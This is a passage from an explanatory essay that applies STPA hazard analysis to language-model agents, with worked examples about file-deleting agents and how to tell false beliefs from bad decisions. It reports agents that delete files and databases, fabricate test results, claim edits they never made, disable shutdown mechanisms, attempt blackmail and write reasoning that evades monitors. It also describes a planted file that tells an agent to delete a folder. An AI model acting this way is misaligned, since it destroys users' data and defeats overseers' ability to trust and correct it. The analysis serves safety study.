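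Silent tool errors, wrong documents and planted text all fit the handbook's first cause, in which the controller receives incorrect information. When the catalogue ignores a filter, the case fits less clearly, because the count it returns is accurate but isn't the one the agent asked for. The Mars Polar Lander's touchdown signal poses a similar problem. The cases in which agents reported a flagged count also fit poorly, because the agents had received a correct warning.

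Planted text often contains a command as well as a false report. An attacker might leave a file in "backup_old" saying that another server holds a verified copy and that the cleaning agent should now delete the folder. In a control diagram, the claim about the copy is spoofed feedback, and the instruction is an unsafe control input from someone with no authority over the agent. A brake computer receives feedback and commands through separate channels, but the language model receives both as text in the same context window. An analyst should write a loss scenario for each, because checking the other server would expose the false report but would not stop an agent that just followed the instruction.

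## How does an agent form false beliefs from correct information?

An agent can act on a false belief even when all the information it receives is true. Thomas puts these cases in Class 1 because the input correctly indicated the unsafe condition. According to Leveson and Thomas, a conventional controller might ignore or misinterpret correct feedback because it is busy with another task, its process model has no place for the new fact, or it updates the wrong part of the model. With a language model, the fact stays in the context window as text instead of updating a stored entry, so the network has to find it, interpret it and give it enough weight every time it writes something.

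### Overlooking a fact

When a layer of the network draws on earlier tokens, it gives each one a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If token *i* has the score *s<sub>i</sub>*, its weight is

*w<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)

Suppose one relevant token scores 5 points higher than all the others, which have equal scores. It gets about 60% of the attention weight among 100 other tokens, but only about 1.5% among 10,000. Real networks compute many such sets of weights in each layer and can learn larger differences in score, so a fact isn't always lost in a long context window. But a line recording that "backup_old" holds the only copy of the records could lose influence as the log grows, even though an engineer searching the log would find it at once.

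Length may not be the only cause, since GPT-4o often contradicted the rankings that Huang and colleagues had given it.

Much of the public evidence about agents that mishandle files comes from users' accounts, which are hard to verify. A 2025 discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, contains several (the site frontpage has a copy). In one, a programmer describes asking Claude to work through a to-do list. The task of writing an app's database queries was already ticked off, but Claude started on it and deleted the existing files before writing new ones. When the programmer asked why, Claude replied that it had thought it was supposed to do the task, and had deleted the files because it saw that the directory already had some.

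Two facts contradicted Claude's belief that the work still had to be done. Claude seems to have overlooked the tick. It noticed the files but didn't take them as a sign that someone had finished the task. Its explanation came afterwards, so it may not describe what led to the deletion.

### Misreading a tool's output

Another programmer in the discussion used Claude Sonnet in a code editor and often saw it treat passed tests as failures. It had not read the test results from the terminal, so it assumed its code was wrong and tried several simpler versions until it could read the output. The false belief wasted time and could also have led the agent to replace working code.

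An agent that appears to have misread a result may never have received it. A third user had seen coding tools cut terminal output until it was useless, omit the contents of a file the user had asked them to send, and leave the model unaware that a command had failed. In those cases, the input was inadequate and the scenario belongs in Class 2. To tell inadequate input from misreading, an analyst needs the exact text that entered the context window, since the terminal may have displayed more.

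Empty output is especially easy to misread. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, but a scaffold that loses an error message also returns nothing. Thomas provides sentence patterns for this step, in which the analyst fills in an input and what the controller takes it to indicate. For an agent, a completed pattern might be "the agent interprets empty output as an indicator that the folder exists". An engineer can test that statement by making the command fail silently, whereas "the agent misreads tool output" doesn't specify which output to try.

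### When training outweighs the text

A model uses the knowledge in its weights to fill gaps in the context window, but that knowledge can also override information that the context provides. Bellay and colleagues' basketball example is a case of this, and Mythos 5's mistake about the date may be another.

One user in the discussion complained that Claude kept forgetting which operating system it was running on, which was neither Windows nor Ubuntu. A plausible reason is that Claude's training data contained many more commands for common systems. A command that suits one system can fail or do something different on another, so a false belief about the operating system affects what the agent expects from every command it runs.

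An experiment could test whether an agent misjudges a folder because of the folder's name or because it overlooks information about the folder. Suppose the agent's context window includes a statement that the folder holds the only copy of the company's records. The folder is called "records_master" in half of the runs and "backup_old" in the other half. If the agent deletes both equally often, it is probably overlooking the statement. If it mainly deletes "backup_old", its associations with the name are probably outweighing the statement.

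A model told always to believe the text it reads would also accept planted text. A designer wants the model to give more weight to a reliable tool output than to an unexpected claim on a web page, which depends on the model tracking where each piece of text came from.

### Inventing a fact

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examines conversations in which a user reveals a task in stages. In one example, the researchers split a mathematics problem into six parts and simulated a conversation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The task was to calculate a total number of calories. In its first reply, before it had the details, the model described four pastries that were irrelevant to the problem. It later interpreted the user's information correctly, but also updated the details it had made up. Its final answer covered the mini blueberry muffins, which were only half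 of the calculation.

The model first invented details because the user had not yet supplied them. By the later turns, it had the correct information but was still using its own assumptions alongside it. The example shows how an early guess can complicate what follows, but a single conversation can't show how often this happens, and larger models may handle it better.

The incomplete answer involves another kind of error. According to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, the model had forgotten that the user wanted a total. In Thomas's terms, that request was a responsibility, not a belief. He notes that a responsibility may be fixed in the design or, as here, arrive as an input while the controller is running. An analyst who attributed the whole failure to a flawed process model would look for a false belief about muffins, when repeating the request might have been enough.

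Agents can also invent the results of their own work. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) reports that Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database in July 2025 and, according to the company's founder, also created fake data and lied about its tests. A user in the Hacker News discussion described a milder case, in which Gemini models often claimed to have changed code when they hadn't, then apologised and made the changes once the user pointed this out.

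A coding agent can discover some of its fabrications quickly. If it calls a function that does not exist, the program produces an error when it runs, and the agent can use the error to repair the code. But if the agent invents a test result, no similar error exposes it. Unless someone runs the tests again, the agent may publish the code based on a result it made up.

### Losing facts in a summary

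When a scaffold shortens a long history, the agent loses access to some of the information, and the summary can also change the meaning of what remains.

Suppose the file-cleaning agent tries to copy 900 files to another server, and the tool reports that it copied 412 before the disk filled up. A summary might read, "Copied the records to the second server." Some records were copied, but the summary implies that all of them were. If the scaffold then removes the original report, the model can't recover the number from its context window. It would have to inspect the server, and it has no reason to do so because the summary doesn't mention a problem.

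Summaries can also omit whether a claim was an observation or an assumption. The claim "The second server has a copy" could come from a directory listing, the user or the agent's own guess. An analyst can usually trace the source in a full log, but a one-line summary may keep only the claim.

An agent may not recognise how much information its context has lost. One programmer on frontpage described how GitHub Copilot damaged a file while editing it and then announced that it would delete the file and recreate it from memory. By then, its context no longer held enough of the original to do so. Copilot's apparent belief that it could reproduce the file would count as a process-model flaw.

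Another user had Claude summarise its mistakes in a file of standing instructions to help it avoid them in future. The results varied, and Claude became less predictable as the notes accumulated. It usually started making the same mistakes again after it summarised its changes in the file. The user didn't compare these sessions with ones that lacked the notes, so the summaries may not have been the cause. But a note about a rejected approach may make the model more likely to return to it.

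### Why an invented result persists

Whatever a language model writes at one step can become part of its input at the next. Scaffolds usually mark which text came from a tool and which from the model, but the model still has to use those labels, because the sentence "the folder now exists" reads the same whether a tool reported it or the model wrote it.

The earlier calculation about a missing folder shows how this can distort a belief. After a silent command and a listing without the folder, the probability of failure was 54%.

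Now suppose that the silence leads the agent to write "folder created", and that it later treats this sentence as a second piece of evidence, as informative as the silence was. It has counted the same evidence twice. The odds of failure before the listing become

(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.20 / 0.90)² ≈ 0.0026

The listing is 99 times more likely after a failure than after a success, so it raises the odds of a failure to about 0.26, a probability of about 20%, and the agent would still be about 80% confident that the folder existed. A language model does not do this calculation, so the figures only illustrate the direction of the error. Each further repetition would make the belief harder to correct.

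Mistakes in the context window can also lead to new ones. Sinha and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many steps and found that they erred more often when the context contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to this. An agent's history can therefore affect both the facts it works from and how accurately it uses them, though keeping a running total is much simpler than managing a server.

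Seeing its own output can also help an agent recover. In another account from the discussion, Claude deleted a program's main source file while trying to remove one unused function. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and restored the file without the user's intervention. The restore command happened to work because the user had told Claude to save a version after every terminal command. Claude noticed the mistake by comparing the task with an accurate record of the deletion in its context window. An agent can't make this comparison if the record contains only a false claim of success.

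### Assuming that a command worked

A controller may treat issuing a command as proof that it took effect. In Leveson and Thomas's example, the flight computer does this when it records an elevator movement without measuring it. In another of their examples, a brake computer fails to brake because it assumes that an earlier brake command worked and that the aircraft is already slowing down.

They classify the brake example as a flaw in the control algorithm, but discuss the elevator example under updates to the process model. Engineers can inspect the software in both cases, so the classification may not matter much. A language model has no separate line of code that records success. Its assumption that a step succeeded may appear as a sentence, such as "the folder is ready", or only in the agent's choice of the next command.

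When a controller wrongly believes a command worked, its next command can be more dangerous than the failed one. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev that landed softly in a crosswind in Moscow in 2012. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment.

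Assuming that a command has failed for good can be equally dangerous. On a military aircraft, people in the cockpit issued a command to close the bomb bay door while a maintenance worker was keeping it open with a mechanical interlock. The door stayed open until he released the interlock several hours later, then closed and killed him. An agent faces a similar risk when a request times out, because the server may still carry it out after the agent has moved on.

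### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in a terminal. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* dates the incident to 21 July. Gupta was working in a test folder on a Windows computer and asked the agent to rename the folder and move its files into another one called "anuraag_xyz project".

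The sequence below combines WinBuzzer's report of Gupta's account with details from the Hacker News discussion. The agent's beliefs are inferences from what it did next.

| Agent's action | What it then treated as true | What was true, on Gupta's account | Check that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considered renaming the current folder | It could not rename a folder it was working in | The same | None needed |
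| Ran "mkdir" to create the new folder beside the current one | The new folder existed | The command had failed | Reading the command's exit status, or listing the parent folder |
| Ran "move" on everything in the current folder | The files were in the new folder | There was no new folder to receive them | Listing the new folder and comparing file names |
| Moved the remaining subfolders separately | The subfolders had joined the files | They had no valid destination either | Checking the destination after moving one subfolder |
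| Tried to move everything back | The files were waiting in the new folder | There was nothing there to recover | Finding the files before issuing another command |

The exit status is a number that a program returns when it finishes, and zero normally means success. The best time to check was after the second action, because no file had moved yet. Gupta identified the missing check as "read-after-write", in which a program reads back what it has just written. The agent had another cue later, when its first "move" command left the subfolders behind. The command had not done everything the agent intended, but the agent responded by issuing more moves.

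Listing the parent folder may not have been easy. The agent said that security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder, although it had just sent files outside it. If this was true, the agent could change a place it could not inspect, and the safe choice would have been to create the new folder inside the project.

Gupta's explanation of how the files disappeared is less certain than the sequence of commands. According to WinBuzzer, the Windows "move" command renames a file when its destination does not exist, so each file took the same name and overwrote the one before it, leaving only the last. Several programmers on frontpage disputed this. One wrote that Windows will not move several files to a single missing destination, and another wrote that it creates the missing folder. A third noted that the output did not show the one file that should have survived.

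These objections may change what the agent's false belief was. If Windows does refuse such a move, the disappearance of the files suggests that the new folder existed. One commenter thought that the agent had created it in the parent folder and later searched for it in the wrong place. If so, the agent was right to believe after "mkdir" that the folder existed, and its mistake was to conclude later that the command had failed. However, Gupta couldn't find the folder either. Listing the parent folder straight after "mkdir" would have shown whether it was there.

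The agent's explanation does not establish whether the scenario belongs in Class 1 or Class 2. The agent wrote that "mkdir" had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. If the failure was silent, the second action began as a Class 2 scenario, because the input did not show that the folder was missing. If the terminal returned an error and the agent ignored it, the scenario belongs in Class 1. The model also generated its explanation afterwards from the same context window, without checking the disk again.

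Gupta had warned readers that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows command worked and had used AI to help write his technical analysis. WinBuzzer repeated the overwriting explanation as fact and left out the warning. The AI Incident Database entry, which lists WinBuzzer's article as its only report, also describes moves that overwrote all but one file, but the entry presents this as an allegation.

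## Can a false belief be told apart from a bad decision?

Suppose the file-cleaning agent's context window still contains the tool's report that 412 of 900 records were copied and the agent's own note, "Copied the records to the second server." The agent then deletes the original folder. It may have believed the note, or it may have registered that the copy was incomplete and deleted the folder anyway because the user had asked for more space. The log would contain the same text and the same command in either case.

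Thomas separates interpretation, the process model and the control algorithm, and an engineer can check each one in a brake computer. In a language model, one network handles all three, and it outputs a command with no record of the belief behind it.

A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let *q* be the probability that the agent believes a complete copy exists. Let *d*<sub>1</sub> be the probability that it deletes the folder if it believes this, and *d*<sub>0</sub> the probability if it doesn't. Then

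*P*(delete) = *q* *d*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − *q*) *d*<sub>0</sub>

A deletion rate of 30% could come from an agent that deletes the folder only when it believes the copy is complete, and wrongly believes this in three runs out of ten (*q* = 0.3, *d*<sub>1</sub> = 1, *d*<sub>0</sub> = 0). It could also come from an agent that always knows the copy is incomplete but deletes the folder in three runs out of ten anyway (*q* = 0, *d*<sub>0</sub> = 0.3). Counting deletions therefore can't distinguish a false belief from a bad decision. The formula also simplifies by treating the belief as either present or absent, though the network may not contain anything that definite.

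The two agents need different fixes. If the scaffold adds a verified list of backups to the context window, *q* falls, and the misinformed agent stops deleting the folder. The second agent already knows what the list contains, so it needs different instructions, further training or tighter permissions. Claude Opus 4.7 may have been like the second agent during the July 2026 breaches, since it continued its attacks after writing that the target was real.

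Researchers who look for harmful aims in models face the same problem. *Model Incrimination* argues that behaviour alone can't establish that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even when told not to. Rajamanoharan and Nanda traced this behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, to confusion.

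### The agent's stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer or act. If the agent had written "the second server has everything" just before the deletion, the analyst would have some evidence of a false belief. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a model's CoT reliably includes what influences the model.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, tested this with multiple-choice exam questions. They asked each question with and without a cue, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D, and kept the cases where the cue changed the model's answer to the suggested one. Another language model then judged whether the written reasoning described the cue's influence. Just repeating the cue did not count.

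DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Two other reasoning models did so in 47% and 68% of cases. The rates were lower for other cues. When a black square marked the suggested answer, the three reasoning models described its influence in 17 to 35% of cases. When a user objected to an answer and asked "Are you sure?", the models almost never said that the user's question was why they changed their answer.

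In a few of the undisclosed cases, the cue may not have influenced the answer, because 1 to 5% of answers changed even without a cue. The cues typically switched 10 to 30% of answers.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, individual models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. The average for the least acknowledged kind of hint was 35.5%. These rates also depend on how researchers classify the text. Young had found that three classification methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 answers.

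A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. An analyst who sees only the final answer may therefore miss most of them. This is a problem with agents such as Codex, which returns the model's earlier reasoning encrypted.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model can leave a hint out of its written reasoning without being unfaithful, because a network's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step narrative. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) treats written reasoning as a scratchpad for memory and planning, and suggests that it may still hold enough information for monitoring. If so, the scratchpad should be most useful to an analyst when the agent needs it, for example to plan a break-in over many steps. It should be less useful for a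 single delete command, which an agent can write without working anything out first.

A stated reason may also have little effect on the action. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work by Macar and colleagues in which sentences about self-preservation barely changed how often a model attempted blackmail. The sentence "the second server has everything" is therefore a possible explanation for the analyst to test.

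Stated reasoning may be becoming less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The model card calls this a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

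The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra can conceal a reason when told to but don't measure how often it leaves out an ordinary mistake. Overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. Even so, an analyst can't conclude that a deletion was an honest error just because the reasoning contains nothing suspicious. OpenAI calls for ways of auditing models that go beyond reading their chain of thought.

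### Asking about the fact separately

An analyst could instead ask the model what it takes to be true when it has no reason to misstate it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses such questions to separate mistakes from lies. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. One prompt puts the model under pressure to misstate the fact, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is a yes or a no. They count consistent answers as the model's belief. If the answers are inconsistent, they record "no belief" and don't count the model's statement as a lie.

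The benchmark then counts a belief that differs from the truth as an inaccuracy, which STPA would call a process-model flaw, and a statement that differs from the belief as a lie.

In the results Ren and colleagues list for ten models, the proportion of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Current models may behave differently. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but tended to be less honest, which supports keeping the two comparisons separate. To check their method, the researchers asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its earlier statements had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest.

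Most of MASK concerns facts that models learned in training, whereas the number of records on the second server appears only in the agent's context window. MASK does have a category for facts supplied in the prompt, but according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), it includes no belief questions because the model has already been given the facts. The benchmark therefore relies on the assumption that the model read them correctly, while an analyst investigating the deletion needs to find out whether it did.

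The analyst could estimate *q* by making many copies of the context window from just before the deletion and adding a neutral question to each, such as "Which of the records are on the second server?" Suppose the model answers "all of them" in 5% of the copies. Then *q* is about 0.05, and because *d*<sub>1</sub> can't exceed 1, a false belief can account for at most 5 of the 30 percentage points.

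This estimate assumes that the question doesn't change the belief it is meant to measure. But the question directs the model to the tool's report, which the model may have overlooked when choosing a command. A correct answer shows that the model could work out the fact when asked, but it may not have done so before deleting the folder.

### Replaying the decision with one fact corrected

A replay relies on the model's actions instead of its answers. The analyst restores the situation just before the deletion, corrects one fact in the text and lets the model choose again. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, use this design to determine whether an agent failed because of how its scaffold handled information. They keep all earlier steps fixed, edit the context window at one decision, and compare repeated samples from the original and edited versions. They don't rerun the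 whole task, because later steps could diverge for unrelated reasons. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does follow a changed step forward and measures how it shifts the distribution of final outcomes.

One corrected run would prove little because, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out, an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. A replay therefore needs a comparison with a placebo. If the file-cleaning agent deletes the folder in 30% of runs, a single rerun has a 70% chance of ending safely even if the correction does nothing.

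Suppose the analyst runs the agent 200 times on the original context window, and it deletes the folder in 60 of those runs. The analyst then replaces the agent's false note with "The second server has only 412 of the 900 records" and runs the agent 200 times on the edited context window. The table shows three possible results, with invented numbers.

| Deletions after the correction | Rate | Likelier cause of the original deletions |
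|---|---|---|
| 4 of 200 | 2% | A false belief |
| 56 of 200 | 28% | The decision rule |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | Undecided |

If the model accepts the correction, *q* falls to about zero and the remaining deletion rate is *d*<sub>0</sub>. The drop from the original rate is then *q*(*d*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>0</sub>), using the original *q*, and this is the false belief's contribution. In the first row, the drop is 28 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 7. In the second row, it is 2 points with a margin of about 9, so a false belief could still account for up to about 11 of the original 30 points. The analyst would need more runs to rule that out.

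The 28% result could also mean that the model overlooked the correction, just as it may have overlooked the tool's report. If the model still answers the neutral question by saying that all the records are on the second server, the correction didn't change that belief, and the replay can't show what the agent would do without the belief.

A rate of 15% could come from two different kinds of agent. One always takes in the correction and still deletes the folder in 15% of runs. The other misses the correction in some runs and deletes the folder only in those. Clearer information would help the second agent but not the first. The analyst could make the correction more prominent and see whether the rate falls further, although it might also fall because the prominent sentence works as a warning.

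### What else the correction changes

The corrected sentence can affect the decision in ways other than changing the belief. It draws attention to the number of records, may read like an instruction to be careful, and could make the model suspect a test. To measure such effects, the analyst could reword the false note in the same style, as "The second server has all 900 of the records." If this version reduced deletions from 30% to 12%, the wording would account for 18 of the 28 points in the first row and the corrected fact for only 10.

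The apparent source of the correction also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The models then openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. The analyst should therefore put the corrected sentence where the agent's note was, because presenting it as a tool's report would change the source as well as the fact.

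The edited text also has to match the state of the server. Correcting the note makes them match. If the analyst instead edited the tool's report to list all 900 records as having arrived, the agent could check the second server and find only 412, a contradiction that never arose in the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against combining a repaired history with an environment that the original error has damaged.

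A copy of the environment that looks faithful may still behave differently from the original. In a test without a language model, 24 states were saved from a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The saved states had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and including it removed the differences. The final score was the same in every case, so comparing final scores alone would not have revealed the problem.

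An analyst who compares rates over 200 runs doesn't need every run to match exactly. Starting the original and corrected versions from the same restored state makes the comparison fair. A further comparison with the live system is needed to show that the result applies there.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that any claim that something in an agent's history caused it to fail should rest on an experiment of this kind or on a method checked against such experiments. Someone who only reads the finished log can't tell a cause from something that happened alongside it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet applied their full standard to an agent's failure.

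### Knowing the right answer and choosing another

A model can work out the right action and then take a different one. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with Gemma 2 27B in a game where it repeatedly chose among buttons that paid random rewards. They told the model to score each button with a standard method that favours high rewards but adds a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried, and then to press the button with the highest score.

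The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. But after a correct calculation, it pressed the right button only 21% of the time. It much more often made the "greedy" choice, the best of the buttons it had already tried (58% of the time according to the results section, 64% according to the introduction).

In STPA's terms, the process model was correct and the control algorithm was at fault. This also weakens the case for inferring an agent's beliefs from its answers to questions, because the file-cleaning agent could correctly answer that 488 records are missing and still delete the originals.

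However, better information nearly fixed the model's bad choices. When the researchers made it try every button at the start, it performed almost as well as the standard method. The model still chooses greedily, but this does much less harm, probably because the best button it has tried is now also the best one overall.

A fall to 2% in the replay therefore shows that the correction prevents the deletion in this situation, but the decision rule could still be poor and cause trouble when the facts are different. Schmied and colleagues studied only small and medium-sized models, so the gap between knowing and doing may be smaller in current models. They found that further training with rewards made their models explore more and narrowed the gap.

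### When the agent may be lying

Suppose that after the deletion, the agent tells the user, "I believed the records were on the second server." This may be true, or the model may have made up a plausible explanation from the log. It may also have known the copy was incomplete and be lying to excuse the deletion.

The analyst could use MASK's comparison to look for a lie. If the model nearly always answers the neutral question correctly just before the deletion, its later excuse conflicts with the belief it seemed to have. But the scaffold may have summarised the log between the deletion and the excuse and removed the tool's report, so the analyst should ask the question again at the point where the model wrote the excuse.

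Intent is harder to establish. Ren and colleagues wrote prompts that gave the model a reason to deceive someone, but an accident analyst has to find out whether the agent had one. A model that is willing to mislead its user might also answer the neutral question falsely. The replay relies less on what the model says. If the model takes in the corrected fact and the deletion rate stays at 28%, the belief it claimed was probably not the cause. That still doesn't show whether the model lied or made up an explanation without intending to deceive. A probe of the model's activations might help if the analyst has access to them.

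The excuse also needs its own loss scenario. The user is a controller who supervises the agent, and the agent's account is part of the user's feedback. A user who believes a false account might add a better list of backups but still let the agent delete anything.

### Using only inputs and outputs

An analyst may be able to avoid these questions, because Thomas's four classes depend only on what goes into and comes out of each part of the control loop. The tool correctly reported that the copy was incomplete, so the deletion belongs in Class 1 whatever the agent believed.

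Thomas also recommends looking for solutions at this general level and adding detail only if none is found. For example, the scaffold could block the deletion of a folder until ordinary software had compared the folder with a complete second copy. This would have saved the records whether the agent was misinformed, careless or dishonest.

Stopping there leaves the agent's choice unexplained. Thomas would next look for the explanation inside the controller. Without it, a designer has little basis for choosing between clearer information, different instructions and further training.

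The designer also has less idea of what else could go wrong. An agent that falsely believes the second server has all the records might cancel the next backup or tell the user that the old server is safe to retire, and a check on deletions would prevent neither. An agent that knowingly deletes the only copy to free up space might sacrifice something else for the same reason.

Some actions have no simple outside check. Ordinary software can compare two folders, but it can't reliably judge whether an email reveals a confidential plan. If an agent sends such an email, the designer needs to know whether the agent failed to recognise that the plan was confidential, or recognised it and sent the email anyway.

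## Do randomness and the lack of a specified algorithm break the method's assumptions?

In the replay example, the file-cleaning agent deleted the folder in some runs and left it alone in others, although every run started from the same context window. A brake computer that receives the same inputs in the same state should give the same command every time.

The examples in Leveson and Thomas's handbook mostly involve conventional software and human operators. A language model agent differs from conventional software in ways that might make STPA unsuitable. Its actions are partly random, nobody wrote down the rule it uses to choose them, and its supplier can replace the trained network. These objections need separate answers.

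### Why the same input can lead to different actions

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the randomness using an imaginary customer-support agent that is about to choose its next action. The model gives a score of 2.5 to looking up the order, 1.35 to escalating the case, 1.0 to asking for clarification and −1.0 to denying the request. The temperature setting determines how these scores translate into probabilities:

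| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

The software then draws a random number between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the agent looks up the order if the number is below 0.637, escalates the case if it is between 0.637 and 0.839, and so on. A customer can therefore get a refusal even when the model assigns a much higher probability to looking up the order.

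Some software discards unlikely tokens before drawing one. If it kept only the three most probable actions here, the agent could not deny the request. But this setting selects only by probability, so in another conversation an unsafe action might be among the top three.

The draw is repeatable in principle. The numbers come from a pseudo-random generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. An engineer who keeps the seed, the model, the text and the computing conditions the same will get the same output, but the computing conditions are hard to control.

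Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, because the software always picks the highest-scoring token, but outputs can still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports that it asked a large open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

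The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, while 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores when the server is busy. If two tokens are nearly tied, that difference can change which one the software picks, and all the later text may change.

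Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant routines so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), however, argues that forcing a model to be deterministic does harm.

Two names for the same birthplace make no practical difference, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) cites studies that also found variation in final answers and generated code. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) cites evidence that consistency falls as outputs get longer, which would affect agents that reason at length. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), rounding can also shift token probabilities at higher temperatures, so fixing the seed may not make outputs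 repeatable.

An agent's behavior can also vary because of things outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed can't keep a web page or a database unchanged. Even a perfectly repeatable agent could repeat an unsafe action, and a small change in its input text might still lead to a different action.

### Can it happen, or how often?

STPA's third step does not require the agent to behave the same way on every run. The analyst asks whether deleting the folder would be hazardous when no other copy exists. It would be, whether the agent does this in 30% of runs or in one run in a million. The resulting requirement is that the agent must not delete the only copy, and it contains no probability.

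Leveson and Thomas deliberately avoid probabilities. Many older methods assign a probability to each failure and combine the probabilities, which assumes that failures are stochastic, or random in a way that statistics can describe. Leveson and Thomas write that "software and humans do not satisfy this assumption". They also give the example of a manufacturer that calculated that cells in its lithium-ion aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

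They raise a similar objection to aviation requirements such as the one that total loss of wheel braking must occur on fewer than 5 in 10 million landings or rejected takeoffs. Such a limit may have been reasonable when brakes consisted almost entirely of hardware with known failure rates, but nobody can ensure that a system with a lot of software meets it.

A language model that samples its output doesn't fit this argument neatly. In a footnote, Leveson and Thomas call something stochastic if a probability distribution can describe it but nobody can predict it precisely. A sampled token meets that definition. An analyst can also restore a context window, run the agent from that point many times, and measure how often it takes an unsafe action.

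However, this measurement applies to only one context window. Let *u*(*c*) be the probability of an unsafe action in context window *c*, and *P*(*c*) the proportion of the agent's steps that start from that text. The overall rate per step is

*r* = Σ<sub>*c*</sub> *P*(*c*) *u*(*c*)

Suppose the agent deletes the only copy of some data in 30% of runs when it meets a misleading folder name, and it meets one in every 300 steps. If it makes no other errors, its overall error rate is 0.1% per step. Repeated runs can measure the 30%, but the 1 in 300 depends on how the owners of the servers it cleans name their folders. A developer with extensive logs could estimate that proportion for past customers, but the estimate might be wrong for the next one. Leveson and Thomas's doubts about probabilities therefore still apply to *P*(*c*), even where *u*(*c*) is easy to measure.

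Sampling also complicates the search for causes in the fourth step. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, any token could be selected, so "the model happened to draw an unlikely token" could explain any unsafe action. Like "flawed process model", this explanation is too general to suggest a specific safeguard. An analyst would still need to learn why the unsafe token was likely enough to matter.

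### How a small rate adds up

If an agent takes an unsafe action with probability *p* at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe action in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of taking an unsafe control action at each step, its chance of doing so at least once in 5,000 independent steps is 1 − 0.999<sup>5000</sup>, or about 99.3%. For an agent with a rate of one in a million, the chance is about 0.5%. An STPA would list the same unsafe control action for both agents, although a company might reasonably use the second and reject the first. Without rates, the company also can't tell how much a safeguard has helped or how long it can leave the agent unattended.

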